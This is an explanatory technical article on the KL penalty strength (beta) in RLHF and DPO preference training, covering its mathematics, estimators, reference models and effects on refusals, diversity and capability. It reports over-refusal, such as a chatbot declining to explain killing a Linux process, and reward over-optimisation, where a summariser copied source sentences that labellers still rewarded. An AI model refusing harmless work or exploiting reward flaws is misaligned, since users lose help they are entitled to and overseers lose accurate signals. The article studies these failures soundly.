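# The KL penalty in preference training: how its strength affects refusals, diversity and capability

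## Preference training, the KL penalty and the meaning of over-alignment

Preference training is the stage in building a language model at which developers train it to favour responses that people, or a statistical model of people's judgements, rate higher. This can change the model a great deal, so most methods include a penalty that grows as the model's outputs drift from those of an earlier copy, the reference model. The penalty measures drift as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a coefficient, beta, sets the penalty's strength. A higher beta keeps the model closer to the reference. Beta also affects how often the model refuses requests, how much its answers vary and which of its earlier skills it keeps.

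### The stages of training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. The pretrained version completed a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

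Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers show the model prompts with good example responses, and it learns to imitate them. Preference training usually follows, using judgements about which of two or more responses to the same prompt is better. Many current models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

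The older method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the three-step version that became the standard account, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The researchers hired 40 contractors to label data. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. They then trained a separate reward model on rankings of outputs for 33,000 prompts, to predict which response a labeller would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to raise the scores the reward model gave to the language model's outputs. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

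Only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a common choice for turning comparisons into scores, the chance that a labeller prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. If A scores one point higher than B, the chance that a labeller prefers A is therefore about 73%.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can be done with an ordinary classification loss. The loss falls as the model's preference for the preferred response over the rejected one grows relative to the reference model's. In theory, DPO pursues the same objective as RLHF, but it doesn't require computing a KL penalty during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains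 that the constraint is implicit in the use of the reference model. Within the loss, beta scales the comparison with the reference model.

### KL divergence and its direction

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a trained model P and a reference model Q, responding to the same prompt, the formula is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

where the sum runs over every possible response y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Identical distributions are 0 nats apart.

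Take a prompt that the reference model refuses 10% of the time and the trained model refuses 50% of the time, and count only two outcomes, refusing and answering:

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51 nats

That figure is a lower bound, because the divergence over full responses is larger if training also changes the wording of the refusals or answers. No one can sum over every possible response, so developers estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the trained model, computing each one's log-probability under both models, and averaging the difference.

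Putting the reference model first changes the divergence from 0.51 nats to 0.37 for the same pair of refusal rates. The usual penalty puts the trained model first, a direction that machine-learning texts call the reverse KL. Each term is weighted by P(y), so the penalty is large where the trained model often produces something that the reference rarely would, and small where it merely stops producing something. If the reference refuses 10% of the time, a model that always refuses is ln(10) = 2.30 nats away, while one that never refuses is only 0.11 nats away.

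This asymmetry also affects diversity. If training removes responses that made up half of the reference's probability and leaves the rest in their old proportions, the penalised divergence is ln(2), or 0.69 nats, whether it removed two responses or two million. The divergence in the opposite direction would be infinite, because the reference still produces responses to which the trained model gives no probability. SFT minimises a divergence in that opposite direction, with the training data in first place, so it penalises a model for failing to cover its examples, while the usual KL penalty gives much weaker protection against narrowing.

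### The penalised objective and where it came from

Preference training with a KL penalty seeks the model P that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(P ‖ Q)

averaged over prompts. Beta works as an exchange rate between points of reward and nats of drift. In the refusal example, the move from 10% to 50% costs 0.05 points of reward when beta is 0.1 and 0.51 points when beta is 1. It improves on staying at the reference only if it raises the expected reward by more than that. (The exact optimum is the reference distribution reweighted by exp(reward/beta).)

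The idea of a KL penalty comes from control theory, where "KL control" refers to problems in which an agent maximises a reward while staying close to some prior way of acting. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to neural networks that generate sequences. They first trained a network on data, kept a fixed copy of it, and then trained another network by reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from the copy. They used this method to generate melodies, with rules of music theory as the reward, and strings that encode drug-like molecules. Because they did not trust either reward to capture everything that makes a good melody or a useful molecule, they used the penalty to preserve what the network had learned from data. The penalty also encouraged varied samples. Their objective divides the reward by a constant c, while later papers multiply the penalty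 by beta, but the trade-off is the same.

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, credits this work with bringing KL control to dialogue agents, but the dialogue work came a little later. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) describes chatbots trained on a fixed set of human conversations, with rewards based on signals such as the user's sentiment and the length of the chat. Because the chatbots could not try out new replies during training, reinforcement learning would tend to overrate replies that the data hardly covered. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained model's distribution counters this by keeping the chatbots close to replies the pretrained model was likely to produce.

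Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, then applied the penalty to a large pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with a reward model trained on human comparisons. They subtracted β × ln(P(y)/Q(y)) from the reward of each sampled response, for three reasons. The penalty rewards variety. It also keeps the model's output within the range of text that the reward model can score validly. In the style tasks, it was part of the task itself, because labellers judged only whether a continuation was, say, positive and happy, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. For summarisation they fixed β at 0.1 on one dataset and 0.03 on another. For the style tasks they adjusted it during training to reach a chosen divergence.

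The KL penalty is still the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF, according to Lambert's RLHF Book, whose text runs to 2026. But he reports that many recipes for reasoning models now leave it out, as do recent recipes for models that use tools over many steps, including those of GLM-5 and Kimi K3. One reason he gives is that a reward based on checking answers is much harder to over-optimise than a learned reward.

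### What over-alignment means

"Over-alignment" has no settled definition. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on health advice, use it for excessive caution, by analogy with overfitting. They acknowledge an earlier, nearly opposite informal use, in which an over-aligned system leans too heavily on the user's views, a fault more often called sycophancy. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, count unwanted disclaimers as well as refusals, because a court clerk has no use for a translation with an added moral comment. When they asked the model Gemma 4 to translate passages from Swiss criminal rulings, it refused 0.2% of the time but attached a warning to 26.5% of its outputs.

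Both papers define over-alignment by behaviour, but answering questions about beta requires a definition that also includes the cause. Over-alignment here means the loss of wanted behaviour caused by optimising too far for a preference signal. It has three main symptoms.

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. The RLHF Book reproduces a well-known case from 2023 in which a chatbot refused to explain how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program), saying it could not help harm living beings.

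Lost diversity means a model's responses to the same prompt become too alike. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to objectives that concentrate probability on a narrow set of preferred responses.

Lost capability means the model gets worse at tasks it could do before. Ouyang and colleagues saw it in reading comprehension and translation, among other tasks, and called it an "alignment tax".

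None of these symptoms proves the cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which some families of models lost the most diversity during SFT, before preference training began. Refusals can also start during SFT. Wuhrmann and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Bianchi and colleagues found that too many safety examples in fine-tuning data taught models to refuse benign requests. A KL penalty applied later cannot have caused this fault, though it may well preserve it.

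Over-alignment is narrower than misalignment. Ouyang and colleagues consider a model aligned if it acts as its user intends, including in ways the user leaves unstated, such as being honest. A purely pretrained model is misaligned by that standard, but it isn't over-aligned because it has had no preference training. An over-aligned model is also misaligned because it fails its user, for example by refusing to discuss Linux processes. A model becomes over-aligned when some preference pressure improves it and further pressure then makes it worse in some way.

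That path also separates over-alignment, at least in principle, from the effect of a badly chosen reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) ties over-optimisation, the nearest technical term, to optimisation pressure that rises too far. If the reward favours the wrong thing from the outset, however, even gentle pressure does damage. For example, on news articles, a summarisation model that Ziegler and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning alone on 60,000 human labels copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time. Labellers still preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries in 84% of comparisons. The team concluded that labellers had been rewarding something other than the quality the team wanted the model to learn, probably because copying is quick to check. A higher beta would have held the model closer to its starting point, but it would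 not have changed what labellers rewarded.

Real cases are usually hard to separate this way, because every learned reward has errors and stronger optimization makes them matter more. Even the Linux refusal is a doubtful example of over-alignment in the causal sense. The RLHF Book argues that blaming the training method for such failures is inaccurate, and points to the developers' data guidelines and to deployment settings such as the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message.

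### Two opposite meanings of "strength"

Strong regularisation works against strong alignment, because a stronger KL penalty leaves less room for the preferences to change the model. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) calls beta the "KL strength", which is accurate but easy to misread as the strength of the alignment. *DeRaDiff* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to image generators, notes that an infinite regularisation strength gives back the reference model, as if no alignment had taken place. If a model seems "too strongly aligned", beta may have been too low, or some other source of preference pressure, such as the length of training, may have been too high.

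Developer documentation shows how easily the two are confused. In OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, a guide to its fine-tuning service, beta runs from 0 to 2. A high value is "more conservative" and favours the model's previous behaviour, while a low one is "more aggressive" in favouring the new preferences, which matches the objective. In AWS's *DPO*, the guide for Amazon's equivalent service, the same coefficient "controls how strongly the model enforces preference rankings". Most readers would take this to mean that raising beta strengthens the effect of the preferences, and they would adjust it in the wrong direction. The AWS guide also calls beta an "inverse temperature", which has some basis, since beta multiplies the comparison between the two responses in the DPO loss. But because of that multiplication, a higher beta means that a smaller departure from the reference is enough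 to account for the same human preference, so the trained model changes less.

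## What the coefficient beta sets

For a given reward and reference model, each value of beta determines one optimal distribution over responses. Most of the theory of beta follows from this distribution's simple formula. A real training run can stop well short of this optimum or move toward a slightly different one, so two runs with the same beta can produce very different models.

### The tilted reference

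Take a single prompt, with P for the trained model and Q for the reference model as before, and let r(y) be the reward for response y. The penalised objective is then an average over the trained model's own responses:

average of [ r(y) − β × ln( P(y) / Q(y) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns the task from maximising into minimising:

average of [ ln( P(y) / Q(y) ) − r(y)/β ]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the two terms combine into a single logarithm, that of P(y) divided by Q(y) × exp(r(y)/β). The values in that denominator don't add up to 1, so they do not yet form a probability distribution. Dividing them by their sum, Z, fixes this:

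T(y) = Q(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ Q(y) × exp( r(y)/β )

The quantity to minimise is now

KL(P ‖ T) − ln Z

Z depends on the reference, the reward and beta, but not on P, so training can reduce only the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible P is T. Rafailov and colleagues give the full derivation and cite a 2007 paper on robot control among its precedents. Lambert calls T the "reward-tilted reference".

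Z drops out when one compares two responses to the same prompt:

T(A)/T(B) = Q(A)/Q(B) × exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give response A or response B, and A's reward is one point higher. At a beta of 1, the odds of A over B are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, so A's probability is 73%. At a beta of 0.1, the odds are e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, and A's probability is 99.995%. At a beta of 10, it is only 52.5%.

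Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers also prefer A 73% of the time, so at a beta of 1 a model that starts out indifferent between the two responses ends up choosing A as often as they do. At a beta of 0.1 it almost always chooses A, even though more than a quarter of the labellers' judgements favoured the other response. A low beta, which means a weak KL penalty, makes a model more one-sided than the people whose preferences it learned.

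The reference model still matters at low betas. Suppose response A's reward is one point higher than B's, but the reference produces B a thousand times as often as A. With a beta of 0.1, A becomes only 22 times as likely as B, and with a beta of 1, B remains 368 times as likely as A. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero however high its reward. Language models give almost every string of tokens some probability, but it can be so small that the response never appears in training.

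### The Bayesian reading

The formula for T has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The reference model is the prior, and exp(r(y)/β) stands in for the likelihood.

If r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a reader finds response y acceptable, and beta is 1, the optimal policy T is exactly the reference model's distribution conditional on the reader accepting the response. For example, suppose the reference model replies politely 60% of the time and rudely 40%, and the reader accepts 90% of polite replies and 10% of rude ones. T is then polite 93% of the time. Halving beta to 0.5 squares the acceptance probabilities, which raises the polite share to 99%. This is the distribution conditional on two such readers independently accepting the response.

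At a beta of 0.1, the reward counts as much as though ten independent readers had given the same score. But preference training normally uses one reward model, so the tenfold weight also applies to that model's mistakes.

This reading gives the penalty a purpose beyond keeping training stable. Without a penalty, maximising reward would put all the probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward were perfect. People disagree about whether that is a fault. If a language model is a description of how people write, preferences should update that description without replacing it. But if the model is a tool for choosing the best response, a developer who wants variety should reward it directly, and keeping the model close to the reference is a substitute for whatever the reward leaves out.

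The Bayesian view also distinguishes two ways training can go wrong. The target T may be wrong because the reward is poor or beta is badly chosen, or training may fail to reach a good target.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

RLHF moves a model towards T by sampling responses and scoring them. DPO starts from the same formula but solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β × ln( T(y) / Q(y) ) + β × ln Z

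For a language model Z is a sum over every possible response, which makes it too expensive even to estimate well. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, however, and Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Write w for the preferred response, l for the rejected one, and σ(d) for 1/(1 + e^−d). The chance that a labeller prefers w is then

σ( β × ln( T(w)/Q(w) ) − β × ln( T(l)/Q(l) ) )

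DPO replaces T with P, the model in training, and adjusts P to make the labellers' actual choices as likely as possible. The loss for one pair is

−ln σ( β × G ), where G = ln( P(w)/Q(w) ) − ln( P(l)/Q(l) )

G is the log-ratio gap. It measures, in nats, how far training has shifted the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one.

In theory, leaving out the separate reward model loses nothing. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference gives every response some probability, every reward function has a model P that represents it in this way, up to a constant for each prompt. The constant doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the labellers' predicted choices nor T.

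The gradient of the loss shows what each training step does:

−β × σ( −β × G ) × [ ∇ln P(w) − ∇ln P(l) ]

Each training step moves against the gradient, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−βG) is the probability, computed by treating the model as a reward model, that the labeller would have preferred the rejected response. It is close to 1 for pairs the model ranks wrongly and close to 0 for pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

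Where labellers disagree, the loss has a definite minimum. If 73% of them prefer w, the best fit has β × G equal to 1, so the gap is 1 nat at a beta of 1 and 10 nats at a beta of 0.1, as the formula for T requires. (If every label on a pair agrees, there is no minimum, and DPO can keep widening the gap without bound.)

### Gap, margin and update

DPO training logs usually show a "reward" for each response, which is β times the log-ratio of the trained model to the reference. The logged margin is the difference between the two rewards in a pair, or β times the gap G. It is easy to mistake this margin for G itself, or for a measure of how strongly training is updating the model.

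The table uses the two values of beta from Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts and 0.1 for most other work. The last column is β × σ(−βG), a pair's weight in the gradient.

| Beta | Log-ratio gap (nats) | Logged margin | Weight on the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 0.003 |

At the start of training the model equals the reference, so every gap is zero and the higher beta gives each pair five times the weight that the lower beta does. But its weight falls much faster as the gap grows, and at 10 nats it is about an eighth of the weight at the lower beta. DPO training with a high beta can therefore start with larger updates and still change the model less overall. However, Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size,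 so a constant factor such as beta largely cancels out of the step.

Equal logged margins can also correspond to very different changes in the model. At a beta of 0.5, a margin of 1 means a gap of 2 nats, or about a sevenfold shift in the odds. At a beta of 0.1, the same margin means a gap of 10 nats, or a 22,000-fold shift. Dividing each margin by its run's beta gives the gap in nats, which can be compared across runs.

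The gap between preferred and rejected responses is a poor guide to what the model will write. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) found in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* that DPO widened the gap more by making rejected responses less likely than by making preferred ones more likely. The gap can grow even as the preferred response becomes less likely. The gap also isn't a KL divergence, because it covers only the responses in the dataset, while the divergence is an average over what the trained model produces.

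### Why the same beta means different things

The value in a configuration file is the nominal beta. The effective beta, loosely defined, is the value at which the tilted reference would be as far from the reference model as the trained model is. The two differ for several reasons.

The first is the scale of the reward. Reward and beta enter the formula for T only as the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta. Scoring correct answers 1 and wrong ones −1 gives a gap of 2, while scoring them 1 and 0 gives a gap of 1, so the same beta is effectively half as large in the first case. Shifting rewards to average zero, as many RLHF systems do, leaves T unchanged, but rescaling them would change it. A beta copied from another project means little without that project's reward model. DPO has no separate reward to rescale, so the effect of its beta depends instead on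 how far labellers agree.

The KL penalty grows with response length because the divergence for a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token. If a model drifts by 0.01 nats per token, the divergence is 1 nat for a 100-token answer and 10 nats for a 1,000-token answer. At a beta of 0.1, the penalties are 0.1 points of reward and 1 point. When the reward is given once per response, the same beta therefore restricts drift at each token much more in a long answer than in a short one. Averaging the penalty over tokens instead of summing it removes this effect, but it also divides the penalty by the length of the response.

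The effect of beta also depends on how far training gets. Training usually starts at the reference and moves towards T, so a low learning rate or a small number of steps can leave the model close to its starting point even when beta is tiny. The run then behaves as if beta were higher than the value that was set. Lambert plots an extreme case, a run on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 with beta set to zero. Over about a million training episodes, the reward climbed, while the divergence from the reference rose and then fluctuated. The model stayed at a finite distance even without a penalty, because each update moved it only a little.

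Experiments that vary beta often change the learning rate too. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, trained an extra layer of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO at three betas and tested the results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which another model judges answers to difficult requests. The win rate was 10.5% at a beta of 0.1, 25.4% at 0.01 and 23.2% at 0.001. The first two runs used the same learning rate, so weakening the penalty helped. The third used a tenth of that rate, so the lack of further improvement could be due to the slower training as easily as to the lower beta.

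The training method also matters. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning method in RLHF, on a task where GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they could measure each method's performance exactly. Across 22 training runs, they varied how conservative each method was, using betas from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and target divergences from 3 to 12 nats for PPO. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Both methods have the same target policy T for a given beta, so the difference lies in how closely each one approaches it. This is a good reason to compare methods at equal divergence instead of equal beta.

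### Estimating and differentiating the KL term

In reinforcement learning, the code that computes the penalty introduces a further discrepancy. Two common estimators of the divergence from samples are K1 and K3. K1 is the log-ratio, ln(P/Q), for each token. K3 is Q/P − 1 − ln(Q/P), and it usually varies less from sample to sample.

K1 and K3 both equal the true KL divergence on average. On the earlier prompt, the reference refuses 10% of the time and the trained model 50%. If refusing or answering is treated as a single token, K1 is 1.61 for a refusal and −0.59 for an answer, while K3 is 0.81 and 0.21. The trained model refuses half the time, so both average 0.51 nats, the true divergence between the two refusal rates.

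Training uses the gradient of the divergence, and an estimate can have the correct value but the wrong gradient. Changing the model changes both the log-ratio of each response and how often the model gives that response. Subtracting the estimate from the reward captures only the change in frequency, while adding it to the loss and differentiating captures only the change in the log-ratio. With K1, the change in the log-ratio averages out to zero, so subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct gradient, but adding it to the loss gives no penalty, whatever the value of beta.

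K3 gives a biased gradient whether it is placed in the loss or in the reward. In the loss, it acts as a penalty at each token on KL in the opposite direction, with the reference first. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular method for training reasoning models, uses K3 this way. In the reward, K3 gives the correct gradient minus the gradient of that opposite-direction KL, which can push the model away from the reference.

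The table shows how much this matters in the refusal example. It lists how strongly each unit of beta pulls the model's log-odds of refusing back towards the reference's 10% refusal rate. A negative number means a push away from that rate. The last column gives experimental results from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025).

| Estimator and place | Pull when the model refuses 50% | Pull when it refuses 1% | Outcome in training |
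|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward (correct) | 0.55 | 0.02 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the loss | 0.40 | 0.09 | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | 0.15 | −0.07 | Collapse |

The K3 estimate of the KL is never negative, so in the reward it penalises every response, including those that have become too rare. The model then gives those responses even less often. In the loss, K3 instead pushes their probability back up, but about four times as strongly as the intended penalty would.

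Shah and colleagues trained the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. They tried each arrangement of the KL penalty at betas of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every beta. With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at three of the four betas. The stable runs performed much like runs with no penalty, as expected from the mathematics, and the team suspects that the useless term destabilised the unstable runs by adding noise.

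Of the two stable arrangements, K1 in the reward produced better models than K3 in the loss. For Qwen at a beta of 0.05, the relative improvement averaged 6.21% on mathematics tests and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training material. Llama gained more on mathematics (15.94%) than on the sciences (3.65%). So the correct gradient helped both models, but the experiments don't support a general rule that it helps most on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers could not explain the advantage. Compared with K3 in the loss, K1 in the reward led to a higher reference-first divergence and less varied outputs.

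Raising beta lowered accuracy in both stable arrangements. In a separate test on predicting what code does, training without a penalty worked best. The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the copy of the model that generates responses is several updates behind the copy being trained. Asynchronous runs without a penalty became unstable, and a beta of just 0.005 stabilized them, provided the code used one of the two stable arrangements.

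The mathematics applies to any reward, but all of these experiments used verifiable rewards and Shah and colleagues did not measure refusals, so the size of the effect in preference training is uncertain. A report of "beta 0.1" is incomplete without the estimator and where the code applies it, which training libraries offer as separate settings. Lambert notes, for example, that open-instruct, a public training codebase, now applies a fixed beta of 0.05 directly in the loss.

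### Changing beta after training

Because every beta has its own T, finding a good value normally means training several models. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* describes a shortcut called DeRa. Dividing T(y) by Q(y) leaves exp(r(y)/β), up to a constant. Raising that ratio to a power λ turns it into exp(λ × r(y)/β), which is the tilt for a beta of β/λ. So the optimum for the new beta is proportional to

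Q(y) × ( T(y) / Q(y) )^λ

Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, and setting it to 1 gives the trained model. Values in between correspond to a stronger penalty than the one used in training, and values above 1 correspond to a weaker one. In the earlier example, a model trained at a beta of 1 splits its probability 73% to 27%. Setting λ to 10 raises the larger share to 99.995%, the same value the formula gives for a beta of 0.1.

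The exact mixture requires a sum over whole responses, so DeRa works one token at a time. Both models score every possible next token, and DeRa combines the scores before converting them into probabilities:

λ × (trained model's score) + (1 − λ) × (reference model's score)

This is an approximation, because rescaling at each token ignores how well the possible continuations would turn out.

To test DeRa, the researchers trained summarisation models at a beta of 0.1 and used DeRa to imitate betas from 0.2 down to 0.01. They also trained models at those values and had Google's PaLM 2 compare the summaries for 1,000 Reddit posts. DeRa and the retrained models performed similarly, and both showed that 0.1 had been too high, since weaker penalties won more comparisons. The researchers also measured how often a model gave the preferred summary in a human-labelled pair the higher average log-probability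 per token. On this measure, the results for DeRa and the retrained models diverged as λ rose above 1.

The method proved useful on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model that its developers had trained with DPO at a beta of 0.1. DeRa suggested that doubling the penalty would barely affect the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark marked from 1 to 10. The researchers retrained the model at a beta of 0.2 to check:

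| Model | MT-Bench | GSM8K (school mathematics) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 36.47 | 43.58 |
| DPO, beta 0.2 | 7.23 | 30.02 | 54.72 |
| DPO, beta 0.1 | 7.37 | 12.74 | 57.45 |

The higher beta lowered the MT-Bench score for conversation quality by 0.14 points, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have had no reason to choose it. It also reduced truthfulness somewhat, but it restored most of the mathematical ability that DPO had removed.

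DeRa needs both models in memory and doubles the time taken to generate text. Averaging the two models' weights avoids this overhead but performs worse. High values of λ also degrade the text. When asked how to make a fake credit card, Zephyr gave instructions at λ = 0 and warned that this was a crime at λ = 1. At λ = 10, it still gave warnings but began to lose coherence.

The derivation assumes that the trained model has reached the optimum T, but few models do. λ scales the difference between the trained and reference models, including any errors introduced by training. Setting λ to 2 on a model trained with a beta of 0.1 therefore doubles the change made by training, which matches a beta of 0.05 only if the original run came close to its own optimum.

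Zhu and colleagues built the same control into a single model. They added one layer before the first, initially set to pass its input through unchanged, and trained only that layer with DPO. For Llama 3.1 8B, this meant training 2% of the parameters. During generation, one path goes through the new layer and another skips it, and λ sets the mix of their final scores. This removes the need to store a second model, but both paths still run through all the other layers, and generation needs more memory for intermediate results.

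For Llama, the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 3.6% at λ = 0 to 24.4% at λ = 1, close to the 26.2% that ordinary DPO achieved, and reached 34.3% at λ = 2. Results for Qwen2.5-7B show the costs more clearly:

| λ | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | MT-Bench, second turn | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 7.01 | 82.22 |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 7.53 | 77.75 |
| 1 | 45.1 | 6.70 | 72.71 |
| 1.5 | 50.8 | 5.94 | 68.99 |
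| 2 | 50.3 | 5.58 | 65.50 |

The mathematics score fell at every step, while the win rate stopped improving after λ = 1.5. Llama's mathematics score rose slightly up to λ = 1 before falling, so the effect depends on the model. Zhu and colleagues attribute the weaker second turns to their preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations. This is plausible, because an extra round of SFT on longer conversations removed most of the decline. Setting λ to 2 for the first reply and 0.3 for the second also helped, giving a second-turn score of 7.71, higher than at any fixed setting.

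## The target of the penalty: reference model and KL budget

The target of a KL penalty can mean the reference model, which determines what behaviour the penalty protects, or the distance from that model that developers allow. Developers can fix beta and let the distance follow from it, or set the distance directly as a KL budget and let beta vary.

### What each reference protects

The penalty preserves the reference model's behavior, including its faults. Suppose the reference answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and a correct answer earns one more point of reward than a wrong one. At a beta of 1, the optimal model is correct 23% of the time. If the reference were correct half the time, the optimal model would be correct 73% of the time. Lowering beta to 0.1 raises both figures above 99.9%, but it also weakens the protection of what the reference does well.

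Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, observed this effect in DPO. They trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, one based on Mistral and one from the Tulu 2 family, on 64,000 preference pairs, using each model as its own reference. The table shows the AlpacaEval 2 win rate and the ranking accuracy at each beta. AlpacaEval 2 uses a version of GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with its own, and corrects for length. Ranking accuracy is how often a model gives the preferred response in a pair the higher probability.

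| Beta | Mistral win rate (%) | Mistral ranking accuracy (%) | Tulu win rate (%) | Tulu ranking accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5 | 8.50 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5 | 9.38 | 46.2 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4 | 10.46 | 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5 | 7.86 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4 | Degenerate text | 68.0 |

At a beta of 0.1, DPO shifted the odds towards the preferred response in 72% of Mistral's pairs and 77% of Tulu's. But both trained models still ranked fewer than half the pairs correctly, because their reference models had so often favoured the wrong response. Lower betas corrected more of the wrong rankings, until the penalty became too weak to keep the models working properly.

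Each common choice of reference has its own strengths and faults to pass on:

| Reference | What a high beta preserves | Faults it can preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | The range of styles and continuations learned from ordinary text | Failure to follow instructions |
| SFT model | The ability to follow instructions in the expected format | Errors and narrow habits from the example responses |
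| Safety-tuned model | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of harmless ones |
| Stronger model | Judgements that the trained model may not yet share | The stronger model's own biases |
| Moving copy of the trained model | Recent behaviour | Faults that training has just introduced |

Ziegler and colleagues used the pretrained GPT-2 as the reference for summarisation and a version trained further on books for the style tasks. They also lowered the reference's sampling temperature, which made it more predictable than the original GPT-2. DPO normally uses the SFT model that training starts from as its reference.

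Removing the reference model is equivalent to using one that gives every string the same probability. The penalty then rewards randomness without favouring sensible text. When Liu and colleagues tried this on the Mistral model, the best win rate was 12.84%, compared with 16.25% for DPO with its usual reference, and the answers were twice as long.

### A stronger model as the reference

A developer can also train a model with a different, more capable model as the reference. Liu and colleagues tried this with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scores 20.55% on AlpacaEval 2, and Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scores 34.40%. The table gives the best win rate across the betas they tried.

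| Model in training | Itself as reference | Mistral v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The stronger reference helped Tulu a little but was worse for Mistral than no change. With Mistral v0.2 as its reference, Tulu ended up below its original 8.50%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference must be similar to the model in training. The two Mistral models share a pretrained base, and Tulu 2 builds on Llama 2, Llama 3's predecessor. This explanation fits the results, but four combinations are too few to establish it. The reference and the model in training can use different tokens, because DPO compares the probabilities of whole responses.

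For the two successful combinations, the best beta was 1, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when each model was its own reference. A high beta normally keeps a model near its starting point because training normally starts at the reference. If the reference is a different model, a high beta pulls the trained model towards that model instead. Mistral's best score was just below that of its reference, so much of the gain may have come from imitating the reference.

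*Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (Dong, 2025) also uses the reference model to select which tokens to train on. Its method, Selective-DPO, trains on only 40% of the tokens in each preference pair. It selects tokens in the preferred response to which the reference assigns a higher probability than the trained model does, and tokens in the rejected response to which the reference assigns a lower probability.

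With ordinary DPO, a 0.5-billion-parameter model won 13.4% of comparisons on Arena-Hard. Selective-DPO raised this to 14.5% with a reference model of the same size and 22.5% with a 10-billion-parameter reference. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 16.6% with DPO to 26.9% with Selective-DPO and a 33-billion-parameter reference.

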